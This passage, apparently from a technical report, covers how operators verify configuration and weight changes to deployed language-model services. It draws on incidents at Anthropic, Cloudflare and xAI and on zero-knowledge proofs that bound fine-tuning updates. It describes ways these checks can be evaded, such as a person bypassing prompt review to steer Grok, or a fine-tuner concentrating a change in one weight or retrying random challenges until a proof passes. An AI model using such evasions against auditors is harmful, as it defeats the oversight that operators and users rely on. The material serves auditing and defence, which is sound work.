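Changing a prompt, a default or a routing rule can alter a service's answers even if every machine holds exactly the approved weights. Settings usually take up only kilobytes, so a program can compare two complete sets almost instantly. Finding out which settings a request uses takes far more work, because they come from several places and often no single file lists them all.

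### Finding the effective configuration

An operator can check a settings change in seven steps:

1. Collect every setting that can affect an answer.
2. Work out the effective configuration for each group of requests that may get different settings.
3. Write each configuration in a standard form.
4. Compare it with the approved one, and reject any difference that the declaration doesn't permit.
5. Test the model with the new configuration.
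6. Release the change to a small share of traffic, and compare that share with the rest.
7. Keep the old configuration ready, and practise returning to it.

For step 1, *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built around language models, lists the parts that can change: the model, the prompts, the inference settings, the surrounding program code, and external tools such as filters. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook, although the model receives them along with the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites a report by developer Simon Willison that the published text omits these descriptions.

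Step 2 is necessary because a source file may not determine what a request uses. Version 42 in the running example lowers the default temperature from 1.0 to 0.8. A comparison of the old and new files shows one changed line, but the effect could vary between requests:

| Group of requests | Temperature before | Temperature after |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A region with its own override of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
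| Users in an experiment that sets 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A customer whose program sends 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The operator may have intended the last two exceptions, but the regional override is probably a leftover, and it stops the approved change from taking effect in that region. Comparing files also misses changes to the serving software's built-in defaults. Developers often change defaults with little testing. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) found that 50 of 81 changes to default values responded to problems users had reported. It found mentions of systematic performance tests in the developers' records for only 9 of 32 numeric settings.

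With five regions, three products and four experiment groups, an operator has 60 effective configurations to compare. Replacing the four groups with ten independent on/off experiments would raise the number to 15,360. A program could still compare that many quickly, but nobody could test them all.

To prevent false alarms, the program converts each configuration to a standard form by sorting the fields, filling in every default and writing numbers in one way, so that 0.8 and 0.80 match. It should leave prompts and chat templates unchanged, because an extra space or line break can change the tokens the model receives. The operator can then compute a digest of each configuration and sign the digest along with the weights.

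Operators can most reliably read the effective configuration from the program that assembles the model's final input, after it has applied all overrides. If that program logs a digest of the configuration with every answer, operators can look for digests that aren't on the approved list. The program needs to replace details that vary by request, such as the date or the user's name, with placeholders before computing the digest, because otherwise nearly every request would have its own digest.

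For step 5, *Configuration Testing* (2019) recommends running a program's tests with the values it will use in deployment, and rerunning only the tests that a changed value affects. For language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of test cases whenever the model version, a prompt template or the ranking of retrieved documents changes. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and don't require identical text. The number of answers such a test needs is a separate statistical question.

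### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 got past Anthropic's checks in different ways. The table summarises Anthropic's account.

| | Default reasoning effort | Clearing of old reasoning | Limit on reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Purpose | Shorten waits that made the screen seem frozen | Make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after an idle hour | Make the Opus 4.7 model less wordy |
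| What else changed | Answers became less intelligent, in users' view | The model lost earlier reasoning on every later turn | The quality of its code fell |
| Checks it passed | Internal evaluations | Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by staff | Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations |
| How Anthropic found the problem | Users' complaints | Users' complaints, then more than a week of investigation | Removing prompt lines and running broader evaluations |
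| Reversed or fixed | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |

A configuration comparison would have passed the effort change, because the setting moved from high to medium as Anthropic intended. Internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged this tradeoff worthwhile, but many users disagreed. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users kept the medium default. A trial that left some users on high effort might have revealed users' preference sooner.

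The clearing fault involved a setting, sent by Claude Code in its API requests, to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude Code should have sent it once after an idle hour, but kept sending it for the rest of the session. A log of effective configurations would have recorded the error, but someone would have had to look at several consecutive requests to find it, because the first one after the break was correct.

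The fault also stopped later requests from reusing cached work from earlier ones. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An increase in cache misses is much easier to measure than a decline in answer quality, so an alert for it might have exposed the fault earlier. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the related code repositories as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the reviewer would find.

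The system prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, using more evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how much its scores normally vary. With many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely.

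The new line was meant to correct a tendency of Opus 4.7, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Comparing the effective configuration for each model would have shown this before release. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

Anthropic's other new controls include running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continuing to test individual lines, and tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It will also gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, with a soak period to observe the change before wider release. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user claimed the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Anthropic's account doesn't address this claim, but a log of the configurations in effect at the time could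 show whether it is true.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file used by a machine-learning model that judges whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The file lists the features that the model considers. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes so that the model can respond to new kinds of bots.

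The query that Cloudflare used to build its file of bot-detection features didn't specify which database to search. When engineers changed the access permissions, a second database became visible and the query began to return duplicate rows. The duplicates increased the file from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The company's newer traffic software crashed and returned errors. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

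Comparing the generated file with the previous one would have revealed the duplicate features. The query's text hadn't changed, so comparing versions of it would have found nothing. A simple rule rejecting any file with repeated features or more than 200 features would have stopped this one before it reached any server.

Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, but the file went to the whole network at once. Each rebuild produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran the query. The service therefore recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare would have had to release the file itself gradually to limit the damage.

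Customers first saw errors at 11:28, and at 13:37 Cloudflare's team shifted its focus to restoring an earlier file. Engineers had to stop the automatic updates, insert a good file by hand and force a restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare then promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

Cloudflare's configuration changes used to reach its entire network within seconds, according to InfoQ's (2026) report on the company's recovery plan. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, which packages configuration changes and by default releases them gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if necessary.

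### Unapproved prompts at xAI

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot, Grok, used on the social network X. Grok began adding comments about race relations in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. xAI didn't name the person or publish the edit.

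Tests before release couldn't have caught this edit, because it bypassed the release process. Serving machines that accept only signed prompts would have blocked it, unless the person who made it could also sign prompts. Without signatures, comparing the live prompt's digest with that of the approved prompt could have triggered an alert at the first request.

xAI promised further checks on employees' edits, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publication didn't prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an upstream code path had changed Grok's behaviour. An outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific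 behavior* reports.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that part of that instruction never appeared in the history of Grok's published prompts, so anyone who relied on the public files would have missed it. He suggested that xAI update the files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. For this to work, the published text would have to come from the prompt Grok actually receives, because copying it from a source file could leave out the same instruction again.

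### Interactions between settings

Settings that work well separately can fail together. Anthropic says the limit on reply length caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. Twenty on/off settings have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, which would take about 120 years to test at one hour each.

Pairwise testing covers every combination of any two settings. With three settings, it takes four tests:

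| Test | Short replies | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The table includes every on/off combination of any two columns. It doesn't include a case with all three columns on, so a fault that occurs only when all three are on would go unnoticed.

The number of tests grows slowly. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the minimum for k on/off settings as the smallest N for which

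k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests cover up to 15 settings and eight cover up to 35, so 20 settings need eight tests.

The operator builds the eight tests by turning each setting on in four of them and giving no two settings the same or opposite patterns. Every pair of settings then appears in all four on/off combinations. Two settings that were never on together would have opposite patterns, which the rule forbids, and similar reasoning covers the other three combinations. Finding the fewest tests is much harder when some pairs are impossible, for example because two experiments cannot run together.

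Estimates of how many faults pairwise tests find vary widely. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve no more than six. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research in which testing all pairs would detect 70% of faults, but *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) puts the share at about half. Testing more settings together may not help much. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), pairwise tests found an average of 52% of the faults deliberately inserted into industrial software, and tests of every combination of four settings found only 60%.

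These figures come from conventional software, in which a test usually either passes or fails. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each of the eight tests must be run many times, and the share of faults the tests would find is unknown. The tests also cover only the factors that someone thought to include. The clearing fault at Anthropic required an idle hour followed by several turns, so eight tests on fresh sessions would have missed it whatever settings they used.

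Removing one line at a time is better for finding which part of a prompt causes a known problem. For a 20-line prompt, the operator tests the full prompt and 20 versions that each lack one line. If two lines cause harm only when both are present, removing either one improves the results. But if either line is harmful by itself, removing only one may not change the results. For example, a prompt that asks for brevity in two places may still produce answers that are too short after one request is removed. The test results apply only to the current prompt, because a harmless line may become harmful after a later edit.

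### Gradual release and the way back

In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the new configuration first. This tests combinations that nobody planned, because real users have their own settings, files and habits. Facebook's engineers traditionally tried a new configuration on several servers before applying it to a percentage of live servers, according to *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024).

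*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that every code and configuration change at the company must now pass through. At each stage of deployment, the system compares errors, crashes, memory use and other measures on servers that have the change with those on similar servers that don't. If a measure crosses its threshold, most deployment systems return to the previous version automatically. Both groups are measured at the same time, so a rise in evening traffic affects both and isn't mistaken for a fault.

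Engineers began to ignore checks that often raised false alarms. Meta improved its default checks and let engineers test new ones on 30 days of past data. Over a year, the false alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found the reported rate was about right.

Even a well-run system of this kind can miss slow declines, faults in other services that depend on the changed one, and problems too rare to show up in a small group. Suppose a service has 1 million sessions a day and gives 1% of them a new configuration. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 would appear in only about ten of those 10,000 sessions, and reports of it could easily go unnoticed among ordinary complaints.

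Standard measures such as error rates and response times are also poor at detecting worse answers, because a bad answer usually produces no error message and a drop in reasoning effort would improve response times. Behavioural measures may work better for a programming tool. InfoQ describes an independent analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. An operator could track how many files the model reads before its first edit and compare the two groups within days.

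The length of each stage matters too. The software blogger paddo reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that Vercel, a company that hosts websites, releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. These four stages take one day, but problems with a prompt may surface only in complaints weeks later. A gradual release also means that two versions run at the same time. In October 2025, according to paddo, valid settings passed through two versions of the control system for Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network service, and triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft had staged releases and a good copy to return to, but it had no test that covered both versions together.

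A rollback has to restore a combination of weights and settings that someone has tested. If the operator of version 42 returns only the temperature to 1.0, the new weights will run with the old setting, and evaluators may never have tested them together. Returning both the weights and the temperature to their version 41 values avoids this. The operator should then compare the effective configuration again in every region, because an override can block a rollback just as it can block the original change. The operator should also rehearse the procedure, including any restart, before a rollback is needed.

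Restoring the settings doesn't undo what the model has already done. An agent may have sent emails or changed a customer's database while the faulty configuration was live, so the operator needs a record of which sessions used it and a plan for correcting their results.

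## Proving the extent of a change without revealing the weights

A developer can prove to an outside auditor that an update stayed within agreed limits without revealing the model's weights. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Such a proof can be short and quick to check even if the statement concerns billions of weights. However, producing it takes far longer than comparing two checkpoints, and the proven statement may cover less than the auditor expects.

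Shang and colleagues designed three such proofs for the scheme outlined earlier, in which the base model's provider commits to the old weights, W0, and the fine-tuner commits to the new ones, W*. The auditor sets the policy, and the fine-tuner may try to break it by altering the weights in any way. For each matrix, the policy can limit the rank of the drift Δ, the number of changed entries, or the overall size of the change.

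In each proof, the fine-tuner has to answer a random question that it couldn't predict when it committed to its weights. Most of the calculations use whole numbers modulo a large prime q, where a total wraps around to 0 when it reaches q. The software therefore has to scale the weights and round them to whole numbers first.

### Proving low rank

A rank-8 adapter changes a matrix by a sum of eight products, each of one column and one row. To test for this form, the rank proof turns a matrix W into a polynomial in which each entry is the coefficient of one term:

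P_W(X, Y) = Σ Wᵢⱼ XⁱYʲ.

If Δ has rank at most r, its polynomial splits into r products, f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + f_r(X)g_r(Y). The fine-tuner commits to these polynomials as well as to the weights. The auditor then picks a random point (x, y) and checks that

P_W*(x, y) − P_W0(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)g_r(y).

For example, the update [1, 2; 2, 4] has rank one, and its polynomial 1 + 2X + 2Y + 4XY equals (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). At x = 3 and y = 5, both forms give 77. If the last entry changes from 4 to 5, the polynomial gives 92 at that point, but the product still gives 77. The fine-tuner could commit to a different f and g, but no pair matches the new polynomial at more than a tiny share of points. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a 256-bit prime, Shang and colleagues put the chance of a false match below 2⁻²⁴³.

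Merging a rank-8 adapter into BF16 weights almost always raises the rank of the change above 8 because of rounding, as in the earlier merging example. The test has no tolerance, so an honest fine-tuner who merges this way would almost always fail it. Shang and colleagues report that the merged layers in their experiment had an "effective rank" of exactly 8, but that term usually means a rank that leaves out very small components, and the polynomial test includes them. They don't explain how their proof deals with rounding.

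One remedy is to prove that W* = W0 + sBA + E, where sBA is the adapter's update and every entry of E is within half a rounding step of zero. The proof has to cover the rounding of all 16.8 million entries. Keeping the adapter in a separate file is much simpler, because the product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 8 can't have a rank above 8. The auditor then needs only the adapter's shape and an unchanged commitment to the base weights.

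The proof also reveals a little more than it should. The auditor sees the value of each committed polynomial at (x, y), and the value for W* is a weighted sum of every entry in the new matrix. Anyone who guesses the new weights can use that value to test the guess. Other protocols avoid such leaks by hiding the values behind random masks, as *Armadillo* (2025), a protocol for combining updates from many participants, does in its proofs.

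### Proving which weights stayed the same

The sparsity proof shows that at most k weights changed. The fine-tuner commits to its claimed changes, Δ′, and to a list u that marks each changed weight with 1 and every other weight with 0. It proves that the marks add up to at most k and that Δ′ is zero wherever the mark is 0. It also has to show, for a list r of random numbers, that

⟨r, W*⟩ − ⟨r, W0⟩ = ⟨r, Δ′⟩.

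Here ⟨r, W⟩ is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its random number. If the fine-tuner changed even one weight that Δ′ leaves out, the two sides agree with probability only 1/q.

The paper's list of checks omits the condition that every mark is 0 or 1. Without it, a fine-tuner could mark half of its changes with 1 and the other half with q − 1, which acts as −1 in arithmetic modulo q. The marks would then add up to 0 however many weights had changed. Requiring u(u − 1) = 0 for each mark u prevents this.

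A more serious limitation for an operator is that the positions of the changed weights stay secret. The proof limits how many weights changed, but the fine-tuner chooses which ones. A policy allowing at most 5 million changes would therefore accept the faulty version 42 update, including its 37 stray normalization weights.

An operator needs a proof that nothing changed outside a named set. A small modification of the same random check provides one. The auditor sets the random number to zero for every permitted weight and asks for a proof that

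⟨r, W*⟩ = ⟨r, W0⟩.

Permitted changes then have no effect on either side, and a single forbidden change breaks the equality except with probability 1/q, as before. This version doesn't need k, u or Δ′. It makes the permitted positions public, but a declaration normally does that anyway.

The encoding has to preserve every stored bit. A fixed-point number with 16 binary digits after the point can't distinguish all neighbouring BF16 values below about 0.002, so this encoding would lose some small changes before the proof began. Reading each weight's 16 bits as a whole number between 0 and 65,535 avoids this loss, and is enough because the check only has to establish equality.

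If the declaration names whole tensors, the auditor may not need a zero-knowledge proof of which ones changed. The provider can commit to each of the 300 tensors separately. For version 42, the fine-tuner republishes 299 of those commitments and makes a new one for the attention output matrix. Because a commitment is binding, a repeated commitment means the tensor is unchanged. Only the size limits on the permitted matrix still require a zero-knowledge proof.

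Work on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, comes close to this. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) considers a model that a client has adapted on its own device. The model's provider sends a mask of weights to delete, and the client adjusts other weights by a fixed rule to compensate. The client then proves that the new committed model equals the old one plus this update, without revealing either model.

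*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure. The client proves that it zeroed the weights in a public mask and calculated the compensation by the agreed rule. For an image classifier, producing a proof of about 400 MB took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory. Any departure from the agreed edit makes the proof fail, so it establishes more than a limit on the change. But the rule has to determine the new weights exactly, so the method suits a one-step edit much better than ordinary training.

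### A flaw in the norm proof

The norm proof limits the overall size of the drift, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to a maximum ε. It uses m random lists of plus and minus signs, with one sign per weight. For each list, the fine-tuner adds up the changes with those signs:

z = ±Δ₁ ± Δ₂ ± … ± Δₙ.

It commits to each total, called a projection, and proves that the total follows from the committed weights and lies between −τ and τ. The threshold is

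τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where δ is the error rate that the auditor will accept. Shang and colleagues used 40 projections and a δ of 0.005, which gives a threshold of 4.40ε. According to their theorem, an update that passes has a drift of at most 1.35ε, with 99.5% probability.

Their proof of the theorem contains an error that makes the real guarantee much weaker. It starts from a standard result, which limits how often a projection can be large:

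Pr(|z| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−τ² / 2‖Δ‖²).

This is useful for showing that an honest update will pass. To show that a dishonest one will fail, Shang and colleagues need a limit on how often its projections are small. They use the same expression with the inequality inside the probability reversed, but the reversed version does not hold.

If a fine-tuner changes only one weight, by 2ε, each projection is either 2ε or −2ε. All 40 are then below 4.40ε, so the update always passes. Under the reversed formula, the chance of a projection this small would be at most 18%, but it is actually 100%. The fine-tuner could change that weight by up to 4.40ε and still pass every time.

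The test works better on a change spread evenly over many weights, because the signs then produce projections that roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ‖Δ‖. For a drift of 1.5ε, about 0.34% of projections exceed the threshold. The chance that at least one of 40 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 of 500 such updates, or 99.6%. Their formulas predict about 63 rejections. This prediction and the other rejection rates given here are recalculated from those formulas and don't appear in the paper.

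A lower threshold wouldn't fully explain the reported result. To reject 99.6% of these updates, the threshold would have to be about 2.3ε. That threshold would also reject about 16% of honest updates with a drift of 0.8ε, the size the paper used for its speed tests. Shang and colleagues report no false rejections in 500 honest trials. Unless the updates in those trials had a smaller drift than 0.8ε, the experiment probably differed from its description.

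The paper's formula for the number of projections, m = ⌈4 ln(1/δ)/ε²⌉, is also doubtful. At the limit the paper uses for GPT-2, ε = 3.0, it gives 3 projections instead of 40. Multiplying every weight and the limit by ten would reduce the number further, even though the change would be the same size relative to the limit.

### Using the average instead of the largest projection

The squares of the projections are a much better guide to the size of the drift. Suppose only two weights changed, by 3 and 4, so that ‖Δ‖ is 5. The four possible sign patterns give projections of 7, −1, 1 and −7, and their squares average 25, which is ‖Δ‖². For any drift, the average square over all sign patterns equals ‖Δ‖², so the average over a random sample of patterns estimates it.

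Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built this kind of test into a zero-knowledge proof in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Their system is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and send a server their updates instead of their data. Each participant proves that the sum of its squared projections is below a limit set using the chi-square distribution. With 1,000 projections, an update 1.2 times the permitted size will very likely pass, and one 1.4 times the permitted size will almost certainly fail.

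With 40 projections and a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the limit on the sum is 66.8ε². The table compares the two tests.

| Size of drift | Largest projection, spread-out change | Largest projection, one weight | Mean square, spread-out change | Mean square, one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (permitted) | 0.04% rejected | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.35ε | 4% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 0% | 88% | 100% |
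| 2ε | 68% | 0% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 3ε | 99.8% | 0% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

The mean-square test would need about 83 projections to reject 99.5% of spread-out drifts of 1.5ε, so the repair is cheap.

Even a 0.5% chance of passing is too high if the fine-tuner can try again. Shang and colleagues derive the random signs from a hash of the commitments (the Fiat–Shamir transform) so that the parties don't have to exchange messages. A fine-tuner who gets unfavourable signs can therefore commit to the same weights with new random padding to get a different set. At 0.5% per attempt, passing would take about 200 attempts on average, or roughly an hour at the paper's proving speed for one large matrix. The error rates of the rank and sparsity proofs are far too small for retrying to work. For the norm proof, the auditor should choose the signs after receiving the commitment. In Zhu and colleagues'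 protocol, the server similarly contributes a random number at that stage.

*Armadillo* describes how the fine-tuner can also prove the exact sum of squares. Arithmetic in the proof wraps around at q, so if q were 101, changes of 10 and 1 would have a squared size of 101, which counts as 0. The protocol therefore also proves that each value is small enough to prevent this. An exact proof has no grey area between ε and 1.5ε, but the work of producing it still grows with the number of weights.

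A correct limit on the size of a change would still let the fine-tuner put the entire change into one important weight. Shang and colleagues note that limiting the size of a change limits its effect on the model's outputs only under an extra mathematical assumption, and that the resulting bound can be very loose.

### Test results and proving costs

Shang and colleagues measured their proofs on single matrices of up to 8,192 by 8,192. Proof sizes and checking times stayed almost constant as the matrices grew, while proving times rose in proportion to the number of entries. The table gives their results for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The last column is the proving time multiplied by 417, the number of such matrices needed to hold 7 billion weights, assuming one machine proves them in sequence.

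| Proof | Size | Time to check | Time to prove | Time to prove 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s | 3.3 hours |
| At most 100 changes | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s | 5.7 hours |
| Norm, 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s | 2.2 hours |
| Norm, Groth16 | 192 bytes | 3.2 ms | About 11 hours | About 190 days |

Groth16 is a proof system that can handle almost any calculation. Here it proves the exact sum of squares, so its guarantee differs from that of the row above. Optimised Groth16 software would probably be considerably faster than this baseline. For comparison, reading two 14 GB checkpoints and comparing them bit by bit usually takes seconds.

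In 500 trials each, the rank proof rejected every rank-16 update presented as rank 8, and the sparsity proof rejected every update that changed 500 weights under a limit of 100. Both results are expected, since mathematically any violation should fail.

The largest test used GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, which Shang and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA adapters. They applied a different policy to each part of the model:

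| Part of GPT-2 | Policy | Matrices | Proof size | Time to check | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rank at most 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 min |
| Feedforward | Norm at most 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 min |
| Token embedding | At most 200 changes | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 s |
| Total | | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 min |

The combined proof is 127 times smaller than the full list of weight differences, which would take up 216 MB. When the attention policy was tightened to rank 4, every adapted layer failed, as it should.

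The policy also accepted changes that needed explaining. Training a LoRA adapter normally leaves the rest of the model frozen, so the drift there should be exactly zero. Shang and colleagues report drifts between 0.3 and 2.9 in layers without adapters and describe them as well within the limit of 3.0. In a GPT-2 feedforward matrix, a drift of 2.9 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.002 in each of 2.4 million weights. A requirement to prove zero change would have excluded these layers.

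The checks may not have covered the normalization tensors at all. The stated policy groups them with the feedforward matrices, but GPT-2's 12 layers have two feedforward matrices each, which accounts for all 24 in that row. A stray change like the one to the 37 normalization weights could therefore have gone unnoticed.

These timings are best read as estimates of how running time grows, because the prototype simulated its polynomial commitments with software that imitates the interface of a scheme called KZG without its cryptography. Real KZG commitments depend on a trusted setup, in which someone generates a secret number and then destroys it, since anyone who kept the number could forge proofs. Shang and colleagues mention alternatives that need no such setup but produce larger proofs.

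The 0.39 ms checking time for the norm proof also seems to leave out a step. The auditor has to rebuild 40 lists of signs, or 671 million signs for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and a workstation can't plausibly do that in so little time. The reported proving time is 12.4 seconds for both GPT-2's token embedding and a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, although the embedding has about nine times as many entries.

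Zhu and colleagues built a system with working cryptography, which gives a more realistic idea of the time required. For an update with 1 million parameters, a participant using one thread of a laptop processor spent 48 seconds on commitments and 31 seconds on the proof. At that rate, the commitments alone would take nearly four days for 7 billion parameters, though faster hardware and parallel processing would shorten this considerably. Three earlier systems ran out of memory on the 1-million-parameter task.

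### Whether an unrestricted change needs a long proof

Shang and colleagues argue that short proofs are possible only for changes with some structure, such as low rank. They consider a policy that allows a fixed fraction of the weights to change, in any positions and by any amount. According to their theorem, the length of a one-message proof for such a policy must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

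The theorem covers statistical proofs, which must resist a cheater with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't account for commitments. Practical proof systems only have to resist a cheater who can't break the underlying cryptography. Groth16, for example, can prove a statement about any number of weights in 192 bytes, so the theorem doesn't rule out short proofs for unrestricted changes. The drawback of Groth16 is the time the prover needs to generate the proof.

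The argument for the theorem has gaps even within that scope. In it, Alice holds the old weights, Bob holds the new ones, and they want to know whether the versions differ in at most t positions or in at least 3t. Alice produces a proof and sends it to Bob, who checks it. If short proofs existed, Alice and Bob could solve this problem with little communication, which Shang and colleagues take to be impossible.

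But if t is a fixed fraction of n, the problem is easy, because the parties can compare a random sample of positions. To tell a 10% difference from a 30% difference, comparing a hundred random positions would usually suffice, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. For a gap of g positions around the halfway point, about n²/g² bits are enough. When the two cases differ by only about √n positions, however, *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance* (Chakrabarti and Regev, 2010) proves that the parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to n.

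Alice also can't produce the proof as described, because the prover needs both versions and she has only one. A prover who sees both versions can reduce the communication required. For the hard version of the problem, with a gap of about √n, *Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity* (2013) gives a tight bound of order √n when such a prover helps. For 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. The linear bound may hold for some stricter formulation, but this argument doesn't establish it.

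### Proofs of training and of results

Other researchers prove how a fine-tuner produced the new weights rather than how far the weights moved. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers each step of LoRA training: the model's calculation on the training text, the calculation of gradients and the update to the adapter. The main difficulty is functions such as exponentials, which proof systems handle poorly compared with addition and multiplication. For these functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct values. Liao and colleagues tested the method on open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

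A proof of this kind confirms that the fine-tuner followed the LoRA procedure, but not that the training data was suitable, so someone who correctly trains an adapter on harmful examples still gets a valid proof.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by adding a commitment to the data. Its proof shows that a model came from a public starting point through a declared training program, using data from a committed and auditable set. The commitment also covers the data's sources, preprocessing and licences, so an auditor can examine where the data came from. However, an approved source may still contain harmful text.

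Proving every training step takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The paper also cites a proof of privacy-preserving training that took around 100 hours on a small collection of images.

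*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more efficient way to record the weights as training proceeds. The trainer multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the results into a single value. A change to only a few weights is almost certain to alter the results. An invalid update can leave them unchanged only by changing many weights, which a separate spot check is more likely to catch. The comparison is exact, so it can detect the change to a single weight that the norm proof's threshold allows.

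In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer proves how well the finished model performs without proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some test text, so the developer can't adjust the weights to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's loss on that text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. The same method can compare the new model with a committed older one, or measure loss on examples of refusals.

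For text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately. The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the measured loss may differ slightly from that of the BF16 model that users get.

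| Work | What the proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | The rank, number or size of the changes is within a limit | Which weights changed, and how |
| *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* and Maheri and colleagues | The new weights are the old ones plus an agreed edit | Whether the edit has the intended effect |
| Liao and colleagues | The fine-tuner calculated each LoRA training step correctly | Whether the data was suitable |
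| Akgül and colleagues | The model came from a declared program and committed data | Whether the approved data was harmless |
| Liang and colleagues | The model reaches a stated loss on the auditor's text | How far the weights moved, and behaviour on other text |

When an operator makes a small update to a secret model, the most relevant assurance would come from unchanged commitments to the frozen tensors and a proof that the forbidden positions in the other tensors did not change. Proofs of training or loss can add evidence about the permitted changes.

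Connecting any of these proofs to a running service takes another step. Hardware attestation can report the root digest of the files that a server loads, but comparing that digest with the commitment used in the proof doesn't show whether both represent the same weights. A trusted party with access to the weights could check this by computing both values. Without such a party, the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that the same weights produce the digest. For the example model, that proof would cover more than 3.4 million hash calculations.

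## Detecting changes from a model's answers alone

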